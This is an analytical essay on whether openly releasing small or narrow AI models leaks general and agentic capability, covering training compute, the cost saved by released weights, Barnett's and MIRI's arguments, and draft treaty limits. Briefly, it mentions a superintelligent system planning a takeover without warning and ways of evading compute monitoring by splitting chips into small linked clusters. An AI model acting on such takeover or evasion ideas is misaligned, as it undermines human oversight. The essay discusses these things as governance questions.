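# The objection that openly released small or narrow AI models spread general and agentic capability

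## Open and closed tiers, and how models are trained

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders use it through a website or a programming interface. A tiered release rule lets developers publish the weights of some models (the open tier) and requires them, or a state, to keep control of the others (the closed tier).

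The simplest such rule sets a single threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10^23 FLOP. A university group whose model took 5 × 10^22 FLOP may post the weights for anyone to copy, while a company whose model took 10^25 FLOP may sell access to it but may not post the weights.

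This line, the release threshold, could rest on compute, measured capability, how general a model's abilities are, or the hazard that testing reveals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want openness to depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Compute is easier to administer because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. But they consider it a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. European Union law already imposes duties based on compute thresholds, but it does not ban the publication of models above them.

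Whatever the line measures, the rule has to apply before publication, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The files are not very large. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, and notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised processors used for AI) to train may run on only a few.

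### From raw text to a working agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Developers build one in stages, and the stages differ a great deal in cost. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the calendar for its 32-billion-parameter version. (A parameter, for present purposes, is one weight.)

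Training begins with pretraining, in which a model with more or less random weights works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Olmo 3 32B pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, which took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed. The first, "midtraining", used 100-billion-token mixes rich in mathematics, code and worked problems, and the second used long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The three stages took about 47 days in total. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and some skill but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

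Everything after that is post-training. It starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with good responses. For the Olmo model that reasons at length before answering, the responses included long chains of reasoning. The team then trained the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other, to make its responses more like the better ones.

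In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model doesn't need example answers to copy. The score can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or tests code, or from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters that handles text and images, to control a robot by writing Python code. The researchers used nine tasks, each with five random starting points, for a total of 45 task instances. In every round they drew 16 instances and had the model attempt each one 8 times, for 128 episodes. The algorithm compared the eight attempts at each instance and strengthened whatever the more successful ones had done. The researchers used no human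 demonstrations and no supervised stage.

For Olmo 3 32B all of post-training took about nine days, five of them for the final reinforcement-learning runs.

The last component is ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding. It doesn't change the model's weights, but without it a language model can only produce text. The software gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. When the model writes a request to use one, the software carries out the request and returns the result as new input. This cycle repeats until the task ends or time runs out. In the robot study, the tool was Python, and the software returned text and any camera images the code had requested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among the usual tools.

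The stages are less separate than this order suggests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six models, describes adding records of agents doing tasks from the long-document stage onwards, whereas earlier developers saved them for post-training. The Olmo team likewise included instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining. So a "base model" of this generation may already have had some training to act as an agent.

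### What a developer can publish

Each stage leaves behind more than a set of weights.

| Stage | What it yields | What a developer can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | A base model | Final weights, intermediate checkpoints, the text itself, data-cleaning and training code, logs |
| Fine-tuning | A model that follows instructions or reasons at length | Weights, example responses, preference pairs, code |
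| Reinforcement learning | A model that scores higher on chosen tasks | Weights, the tasks, scoring programs and scoring models, code |
| Scaffolding | A working agent | Source code, tool definitions, standing instructions |

Most developers who describe a model as open publish the final weights and withhold much of the rest, which is why Özcan and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source". A smaller group publishes nearly everything. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3, including a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release for a model built on AMD's chips. The largest K2-Horizon model, released in the same way, is much bigger, with 375 billion parameters.

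Özcan and colleagues regard the weights as the most important component for governance, since they hold the result of the expensive part of training and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model for a new purpose. The other items matter to someone who wants to repeat the process or apply part of it to a different model. A release rule therefore has to specify which items it covers, because a rule about weights alone does not restrict the publication of a training method.

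### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model there is a simple approximation, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

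Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 8 × 10^22, just under the imaginary rule's limit for the open tier. The same calculation for Olmo 3 32B, which was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, gives about 10^24, ten times the limit.

Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can take a lot of compute. In two of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^23 would let the developer publish the larger model but not the smaller one.

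The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time (about 23 billion of the 375 billion in the largest K2-Horizon model), and for those the formula should use the number of active parameters. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1% to the total. That share now looks low for models with heavy reinforcement learning. After the first Olmo 3 release, the team ran reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with some 40,700 for the main pretraining run. GPU-days don't measure FLOP directly, and reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently, but the extra compute was clearly not negligible.

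### Three things that people call narrow or small

Proposals to leave "narrow" or "small" models open can refer to quite different objects.

One is a model that a developer trains from scratch on a single domain, such as chess or weather. It is narrow in the strict sense, with no broad command of language, and cannot hold a conversation even about its own domain. Training it may still take a lot of compute. The European Commission gives chess and weather models trained with 10^24 FLOP as examples of systems that are not general-purpose, so the imaginary rule would close them because of their compute, although their abilities are confined. Which models belong in this category is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to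 many tasks. The Commission usually tests whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and AlphaFold 3 would presumably fail that test.

A different case is a general model that a company has fine-tuned for one product, such as a customer-service assistant or a reader of medical scans. The underlying model had broad pretraining, and the product's narrow use doesn't prove that the model has lost its other abilities. Similarly, the robot controller in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* was trained on nine tasks, but it started from a general model of language and images.

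A small general model is trained on broad data and can attempt the same range of tasks as a large model, though usually less well. Examples include Qwen3.5-4B before any fine-tuning and the 7-billion-parameter model in the calculation above. Such a model falls below a threshold because it is small or took little compute to train. It would automatically qualify for the open tier under a compute threshold, but might not under one based on generality.

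### The objection, and what counts as a leak

Restriction advocates are people who want laws or treaties to limit the development or release of general-purpose AI because of catastrophic risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one such treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The restriction advocates' objection to a tiered rule is that small and narrow models, once public, give everyone starting weights, training tools and cheaper methods for building general agents. As these accumulate, people outside the closed tier come within reach of the capabilities it was meant to withhold, and the tier loses its purpose.

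The objection's premise comes from a definition by Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to build one that does, or could be modified into either. Under that definition, testing the model as released is not enough, because others could modify it. Barnett would still permit some training runs with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains, so the definition does not rule out every open tier in advance.

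An open release leaks if it makes a general or agentic system cheaper or quicker to build. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) observed in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that downloadable weights let people add capabilities to a model without the "prohibitive expense of pretraining". This saving can be estimated and used to measure the leak. If a builder could reach a given capability at cost C₀ without the release and C₁ with it, the leak is C₀ − C₁, or 1 − C₁/C₀ as a share. Time saved can be calculated the same way.

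Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. A builder with the same cluster who downloaded the base model and repeated only the post-training would need about 9 days, saving 47 days, or 84%. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the full 56 days at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour for the whole cluster, so the builder would save about $2.3 million.

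But that comparison assumes the builder would otherwise have started from nothing, which is rarely true. Qwen 2.5 32B, an earlier open-weight base model, scored 64.7 on the Olmo team's own set of mathematics tests, against 61.9 for Olmo 3's base model, and 48.3 against 39.7 on coding. Someone who wanted a base model for mathematics and code could have downloaded Qwen, so the new weights saved them little or nothing. Olmo 3 also provided its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, but their value to a builder is much harder to estimate. For the same reason, leaks from different releases can't simply be added together, because a builder who already has something from one release saves nothing more when another supplies it again.

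The answer also depends on who is building. A rich laboratory may care only about saving time, and a small group only about saving money. Chan and colleagues note that spreading a training job over many participants can raise the total cost while lowering what each one pays, so such a method could leak to every member of a group even though the group spends more in total. A leak is also not harmful in itself, since the same saving that helps somebody build a dangerous agent helps volunteers adapt a model to a language that no company serves.

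## The case that every open tier leaks

Since a leak need not do any harm, restriction advocates have to show more than that open releases save builders money. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Turning a released model into a general agent costs less than building one from nothing.
3. That cost keeps falling, because training methods improve and stronger models become available as teachers.
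4. The closed tier protects people only while general capability is scarce outside it.

The conclusion is that a closed tier with an open tier beneath it protects people for a while and then stops.

Premise 1 covers loss of control as well as copying. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, points out that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, compress it for cheaper hardware, build it into an agent with tools and pass on the result, all without the developer's knowledge.

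The reasoning for the next two premises comes from a submission by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the US telecommunications agency. MIRI (2024) argued that outsiders could fine-tune a released model for a fraction of what it cost to train, and that new prompting techniques, scaffolding and fine-tuning extend a model's abilities in ways that are hard to predict. Testers can only try the methods that exist at the time, so a model that is harmless with the methods of 2026 might not be harmless with those of 2028, when it will still be available.

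There is little scarcity to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. In 2024, MIRI estimated a lag of about two years by comparing GPT-3.5 with the open model Mixtral. But these gaps arose without any tiered rule in force, and the leading open models are very large, so the figures are weak evidence of what a tier restricted to small models would do.

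### What follows from which premises

Premise 1 alone implies only that the stock of open models never shrinks. The MAIAM proposal fully accepts that premise and still leaves its two lower tiers open.

Together with premise 2, this implies that the open tier as a whole permanently lowers the cost of a general agent for anyone who would otherwise have nothing. Any given new release may not lower it further, because a builder may already have something just as good, as the comparison of Olmo 3 with Qwen 2.5 showed.

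Premise 3 means that a safety judgement made at release goes out of date. It doesn't mean that the cost will ever be low enough to matter, since a cost can fall every year and still level off above what most people can pay. Better methods also make it cheaper to start from nothing, which the advocates' argument tends to leave out.

Suppose that building a certain agent costs $100 million from nothing and $20 million from an open model, and that both costs fall by a factor of three each year. A group with $5 million could afford the agent after about 1.3 years if it has the open model and after about 2.7 years if it doesn't. The release brings the date forward by roughly a year and a half. In general, with C₀ the cost from nothing, C₁ the cost from the open model and g the factor by which both fall each year,

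head start in years = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g)

If costs fall tenfold a year instead of threefold, the head start shrinks to about eight months. So if both costs fall at the same rate, faster progress makes the closed tier fail sooner but the open tier less responsible for the failure. The advocates' case is much stronger if the costs fall at different rates, for example because copying a stronger teacher gets cheaper faster than pretraining does. Premise 3 therefore needs to be about the difference between the two rates.

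Even together, the four numbered premises do not quite establish the conclusion. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that the cost of building on the open tier will fall to a level that people excluded from the closed tier can afford before the closed tier has served its purpose.

### Barnett's definition and its reach

*The Closing Window* gives the most developed version of the argument. In it, Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they should. He covers AI development in general, including open release.

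His definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" system covers much more than direct harm. Its broadest criterion includes any model that someone could modify to help develop a dangerous one, and this is the main reason weaker models fall into the restricted class.

Suppose a small general model writes passable code but cannot do research, that reinforcement learning could make it a competent AI engineer, and that many copies of it working together could then greatly speed up the development of a dangerous successor. Under Barnett's definition, the small model is catastrophically dangerous on the day of its release, even though it cannot yet do anything dangerous. As other people's methods improve, more models meet the definition without any change to the models themselves.

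Barnett's definition covers only substantial help, and he would let people keep running the AI systems that existed when he wrote, because he judged that they were not catastrophically dangerous. But he gives no figure for "substantial", so a regulator can't use the definition alone to decide where an open tier should end.

He wants to stop such models before anyone trains them, rather than contain them afterwards, because a frontier model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. To enforce a limit on training, a government has to watch a fairly small number of very large sites. To stop people running a released model, it would have to watch every small cluster as well. If eight chips are enough to run a copy, the chips from one 10,000-chip site could run 1,250 copies in as many places. A model that can do AI research makes this worse, since it could improve training methods just by running.

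Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same difficulty for inspectors, who must know about every copy of a deployed model to monitor it. One approach Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to secure the weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely, which an open release rules out.

Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how reversible each one is.

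| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling (getting more from a model by running it for longer); development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing AI chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training (one training run spread over many sites); failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
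| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. Most seem reasonable, but the fifteen pathways don't include the release of weaker models. A small general model counts under this scheme only if it meets the definition of catastrophically dangerous or if its release contributes to another pathway, such as algorithmic progress. The paper therefore makes a strong case against releasing dangerous or nearly dangerous models, but a weaker one against a low open tier.

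### Textbooks, papers and pens

Premise 2 is true of many things that nobody proposes to restrict. A student who has a textbook on neural networks, published papers and a free software library can build an agent far more easily than someone who has to invent all of it. Nobody can recall the textbook either, and better hardware and methods make it more useful every year. If the first three premises are enough to rule out an open tier, they also rule out university libraries. Philosophers say that such an argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would establish something its supporters reject.

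*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes a broader version of this objection, comparing general-purpose models to computers or pens, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will use them for harm. Society punishes people who do harm with computers and paper rather than reserving these tools for big companies. Howard would therefore regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect places such as chemical laboratories directly. Howard was arguing against licensing AI development, but the reasoning applies equally to release.

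One weakness of the comparison is that regulating use requires finding the user, and if a model runs on a few chips in a private building, the authorities may find the user only after the harm. Most criminal law works this way, and it is usually good enough, but not for the harms that worry restriction advocates, which punishment afterwards would do little to remedy.

Advocates can respond to the textbook problem by accepting part of it, as Barnett does. His plan would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes distributed training easier, though he wants the restrictions to be narrow. MIRI likewise warned that publishing training data and source code could speed up careless or malicious developers. This position is consistent, but it means that the problem is no longer specific to models, and a rule about weights would miss much of what these advocates fear.

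Or the advocates can object only to releases that greatly reduce the work of building a model, compared with what builders already had. The textbook has been in libraries for years, so another copy saves a builder nothing, but the weights of a good base model can spare a builder most of the work of training, as Olmo 3's timeline showed. This distinction is sensible, but it has to be applied case by case, and it won't always favour the advocates. A paper that halves everyone's training compute could leak more than the weights of the tenth open model of a given size.

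### Irreversibility and the missing warning

When asked for a number, the advocates reply that nobody can supply one in time. Barnett argues that there are no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how widely hardware can safely spread, how to predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments may not recognize such a point until they have passed it, so he recommends acting early.

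Combined with premise 1, this becomes an argument about unequal mistakes. A government that wrongly closes a harmless model can open it a year later, but a government that wrongly lets a dangerous one out can do nothing. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if it is and somebody releases it, and b the benefit of having a harmless model open for one year. If a year's delay would settle which kind it is, then waiting is better whenever

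p × L > (1 − p) × b

If L is 10,000 times b, a probability of about one in 10,000 is enough to justify the delay. For the scale of loss the advocates have in mind, L could be much larger.

The inequality applies as much to a published training method as to a model, and Barnett rates algorithmic progress as no easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model.

 Irreversibility alone can't separate models from papers, so the claim about size is still necessary.

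The inequality also assumes that the government would learn something from a year's delay. If there is no warning point, the government will know no more next year than it does now, so it will have the same reason to wait. The model then stays closed indefinitely, and the loss is b every year. Advocates can answer that the knowledge would come from research rather than from watching for incidents. Barnett says that defining the thresholds would take a much better understanding of AI development than the field has, which at least suggests that they can be defined. But advocates would then need to estimate how long the research would take.

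Some hazards would probably give more warning than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects warning of criminal misuse, because AI will make an attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and it expects governments to react to the first serious cases. A superintelligent system planning a takeover would try to give no warning. The essay allows that bioterrorism might be an exception among misuse risks, because it is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack might come first. The essay also underrates premise 1, because a ban after the first incident would stop later releases but leave the model used in that incident in circulation.

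The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* treats restriction as a last resort that demands confident evidence. If that evidence can't arrive before the harm, no release would be restricted in time. In 2024, MIRI said developers should release weights only if they can be confident of causing no significant harm. It also held that nobody can know the true limits of a model's capabilities, so a strict reading of its standard would rule out every release. MIRI did not read it so strictly at the time, and counted the value of open access to outside researchers as a reason for making the models of 2024 more open.

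### Some leak and enough leak

The argument supports a weak claim and a much stronger one. The weak claim is that an open tier leaks general capability to at least one builder. This is almost certainly true of any tier that includes small general models, but it is also true of textbooks, so it doesn't justify a restriction. The stronger claim is that an open tier gives general capability to the people the closed tier excludes so much earlier than they would otherwise get it that the closed tier fails in its purpose.

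Supporting the strong claim requires measuring how much money and time it takes to reach a named capability from the best model the open tier allows, using the best known methods. It also requires measuring how much it takes without the open tier but with everything else that builders can get, including published papers, earlier models, foreign releases, paid access to closed models and stolen weights. The claim further depends on how fast each of these amounts is falling, how many groups have enough for the first but not the second, and how long the closed tier has to keep the capability from spreading.

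How hard it would be to gain the same capability without the open tier is especially difficult to estimate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with the existing alternatives. Gaining the capability without open models may also be easier than advocates of restriction assume. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that theft is the greater danger, because a closed model is only a few terabytes of data and one person with access could take it.

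The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose that each of ten successive releases cuts the cost of building an agent by 10% from the previous level. Each cut looks minor, but together they reduce the cost by 65%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that models can each look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The strong claim is about a whole tier, so it needs a fixed baseline, but someone deciding on a single release still needs to know what that release adds.

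The answer also differs from one group to another. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that already has a dangerous model and asks how much its release would add for each group. If a group would find an adequate substitute at a yearly rate λ, then the expected gain from release, t years later, is

gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is the usefulness of the capability to that group. With Commey's illustrative rates, release adds 39% of q after one year for sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) and 50% for defenders (λ = 0.70). After three years the figures are 6% and 12%. For opportunists with no other route, λ is close to zero and release adds nearly all of q. These rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies that Commey compares comes out best under some of them.

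A lower open tier is different because its models don't yet have the dangerous capability, so somebody has to add it. Opportunists, who gain most from a finished model, are the least able to finish one, and a well-funded state can probably manage without the open tier. The strong claim is therefore mostly about groups with enough skill and money to build on an open model but not enough to do without one. Astral Codex Ten implies that there are few such groups, since people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it as a frontier laboratory would. Barnett's concern about automated AI research suggests there could be more, because a group needs much less skill of its own if the model can do the engineering.

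## What the restriction proposals would forbid and permit

Few opponents of an open tier have proposed a law against open release. Their proposals instead limit training, chips and research, and readers usually have to infer from those limits whether publishing a given set of weights would be legal.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The treaty would be between the United States and China, and other states could join. It would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

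### Three compute limits

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Smaller runs need permission if they exceed 10^22 FLOP. Below that, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less, using 2025 methods, to be safe, and because it leaves some margin for better methods. They would have preferred to limit capability but, like Barnett, doubt that anyone can predict it before training. The limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Olmo 3 32B took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, so the treaty would have banned it.

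To get permission, a developer would have to report all its training code and data, with an estimate of the total compute, before starting. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist maintained by an international technical body. That body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. A university group training a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would have to meet all these requirements.

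The head of the technical body may change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

The limits apply to AI of every kind, including narrow models. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. But the technical body can make exceptions for work it considers safe, and the draft names self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or give a smaller run a presumption of approval.

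Many scientific models wouldn't need an exception. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which proposes a looser regime, puts AlphaFold's training compute at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's. That is roughly 10^20 FLOP, far below the level that requires permission. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, like the one in the European Commission's example, would be at the limit.

### Old weights, new weights and published methods

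No article of the draft treaty deals with publishing weights. Scher and colleagues concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using" models that are already public, though they think governments could still prevent large modifications.

How much this concession permits depends on when the treaty comes into force. The treaty would in effect create an open tier of every model released before then, however large, so each strong open model released in the meantime makes that tier more capable. The concession also assumes that merely running these models is safe. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, judged the systems of their day acceptable to run, but someone would need to reassess this for the open models of each later year.

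The draft lets a developer train a new general-purpose model with less than 10^22 FLOP and post it online without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs approval for the training run, but no explicit rule requires approval for the release. Inspectors could perhaps make secrecy a condition of their approval.

Once the treaty takes effect, nothing in it explicitly stops a company from publishing the weights of a large closed model that it trained earlier with more than 10^24 FLOP. Article I obliges governments not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", and no later article describes release. In an appendix on what governments could do now, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open-weight models that might help people make biological or other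 weapons of mass destruction, so they may see release as a matter for separate rules.

The draft is much stricter about methods. Article VIII restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or of evading the compute limits
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

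An international office would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue if the office can review it, and "banned" work. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a team could lawfully publish the weights of a small general model but might commit an offence by publishing a new technique that cut the compute needed to train it tenfold. Like Barnett, they thus accept part of the textbook problem. No article of the proposal mentions distillation. A new form of distillation that needed much less compute could count as banned research, but a developer could freely use a known form below 10^22 FLOP.

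### What sixteen chips can do

To enforce its limits on training compute, the draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU, to be in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Anyone with 16 or fewer may keep them anywhere without monitoring.

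One H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen can perform about 1.58 × 10^16. Dividing the compute limits by that speed gives the times in the table's first row. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, with the chips working at half their peak speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. The second row assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. The other rows assume six operations per parameter per token.

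| | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on 16 H100s at full use | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| Time at 40% of peak speed | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| Training tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Training tokens for 7 billion parameters | 240 billion | 2.4 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Training tokens for 32 billion parameters | 52 billion | 520 billion | 5.2 trillion |

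Scher and colleagues cite the week and the two years to show that their chip rule and compute limits fit together. A small group could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips, but 10^24 would be "somewhat impractical". They don't comment on the middle column, which matters more here because 10^23 FLOP is the limit on post-training. A run of that size would take 73 days, and even six months would be quite practical. The chip rule therefore supports the ban on large pretraining runs much better than the ban on large modifications of open models.

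A group that obeys the law could still use 10^22 FLOP to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 52 billion more tokens, about half of one of the Olmo team's midtraining mixes. Supervised fine-tuning normally takes far less compute. Long reinforcement-learning runs are more likely to hit the limits. The Olmo team's extra reinforcement learning, about 4,700 GPU-days, would take sixteen GPUs almost ten months. On H100s running at full speed, it would use 4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the post-training limit. At a quarter of full speed, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, it would be right at the limit.

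The limits apply to each run, and the draft doesn't specify whether several runs on the same weights are counted together. If they aren't, a group could do a 10^22 FLOP run every week and put 10^23 FLOP into a model in ten weeks without asking permission. A final treaty would presumably close this loophole.

Sixteen H100s could also run the strongest open models, because their combined 1,280 GB of memory is enough to hold the roughly one terabyte of weights in such a model. Under the draft, an unmonitored group could lawfully download one, give it tools and use it, as long as the group did no large-scale training.

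MIRI has since tightened the definition of a cluster, though for a different reason. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how somebody could hide thousands of GPUs in small groups, each below the limit, and link them over the internet to train one large model. The definition now also covers clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so the change makes no difference to a group with only that many.

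Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, suggest a lower limit in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. With eight GPUs, all the times in the table's first two rows would double, so 10^23 FLOP would take almost five months at full use. The limit applies to chips, so it doesn't ban the release of weights or treat narrow models differently from general ones. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible future limit, but they expect even clusters of under 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

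### From a ban on possession to graduated tiers

The limits in other proposals differ from the MIRI draft's by up to several orders of magnitude. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents an early model treaty with limits close to MIRI's, while Aguirre's limits are far higher.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
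| Permission, safeguards or reporting above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Closer monitoring of chips above | 16 H100s | "Large concentrations", with no figure | About 1,000 H100s |

Miotti's treaty is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the only one of these texts that clearly covers released weights. It would ban developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP. Publishing such a model would be an illegal transfer, and anyone who had already downloaded one would have to delete it. MIRI's later draft leaves this out as unworkable.

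Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, Miotti's treaty would require developers and users to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security and outside audits. A state that took information security to mean keeping the weights secret would end open release in this range too. Below 10^21 FLOP, the treaty itself imposes no compute-based duties, but a model with one billion parameters would reach that limit after training on about 170 billion tokens. The limit is roughly a tenth of the compute that the MIRI draft would let anyone use without permission. Narrow models get no exemption from the compute cap.

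One of Miotti's emergency measures, withdrawing access to a dangerous model through its programming interface, depends on the ban on transfer having held.

Miotti later founded ControlAI, a campaign group whose plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and then develop a science of AI under human control. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own plan, with outright prohibitions and a single international body carrying out all frontier development. Companies would then have no new frontier models to release. This arrangement leaves room for the open release of small general models but doesn't guarantee it. The plan doesn't target narrow AI. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* includes a segment on the benefits of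 narrow AI.

Aguirre's own proposal depends less on compute than on what a system can do. He asks whether it is strong in autonomy (acting over many steps without supervision), generality (handling tasks nobody trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts at what it does best).

| Strong in | Examples that follow from Aguirre's lists | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Simple image classifiers | None |
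| One | GPT-4, AlphaFold, self-driving cars | None for training; rules on deployment that depend on the risk and use |
| Two | MuZero, a game-playing system | Registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before deployment |
| All three | Full artificial general intelligence | Government approval before training; proof of control, including an off switch that nobody can remove |

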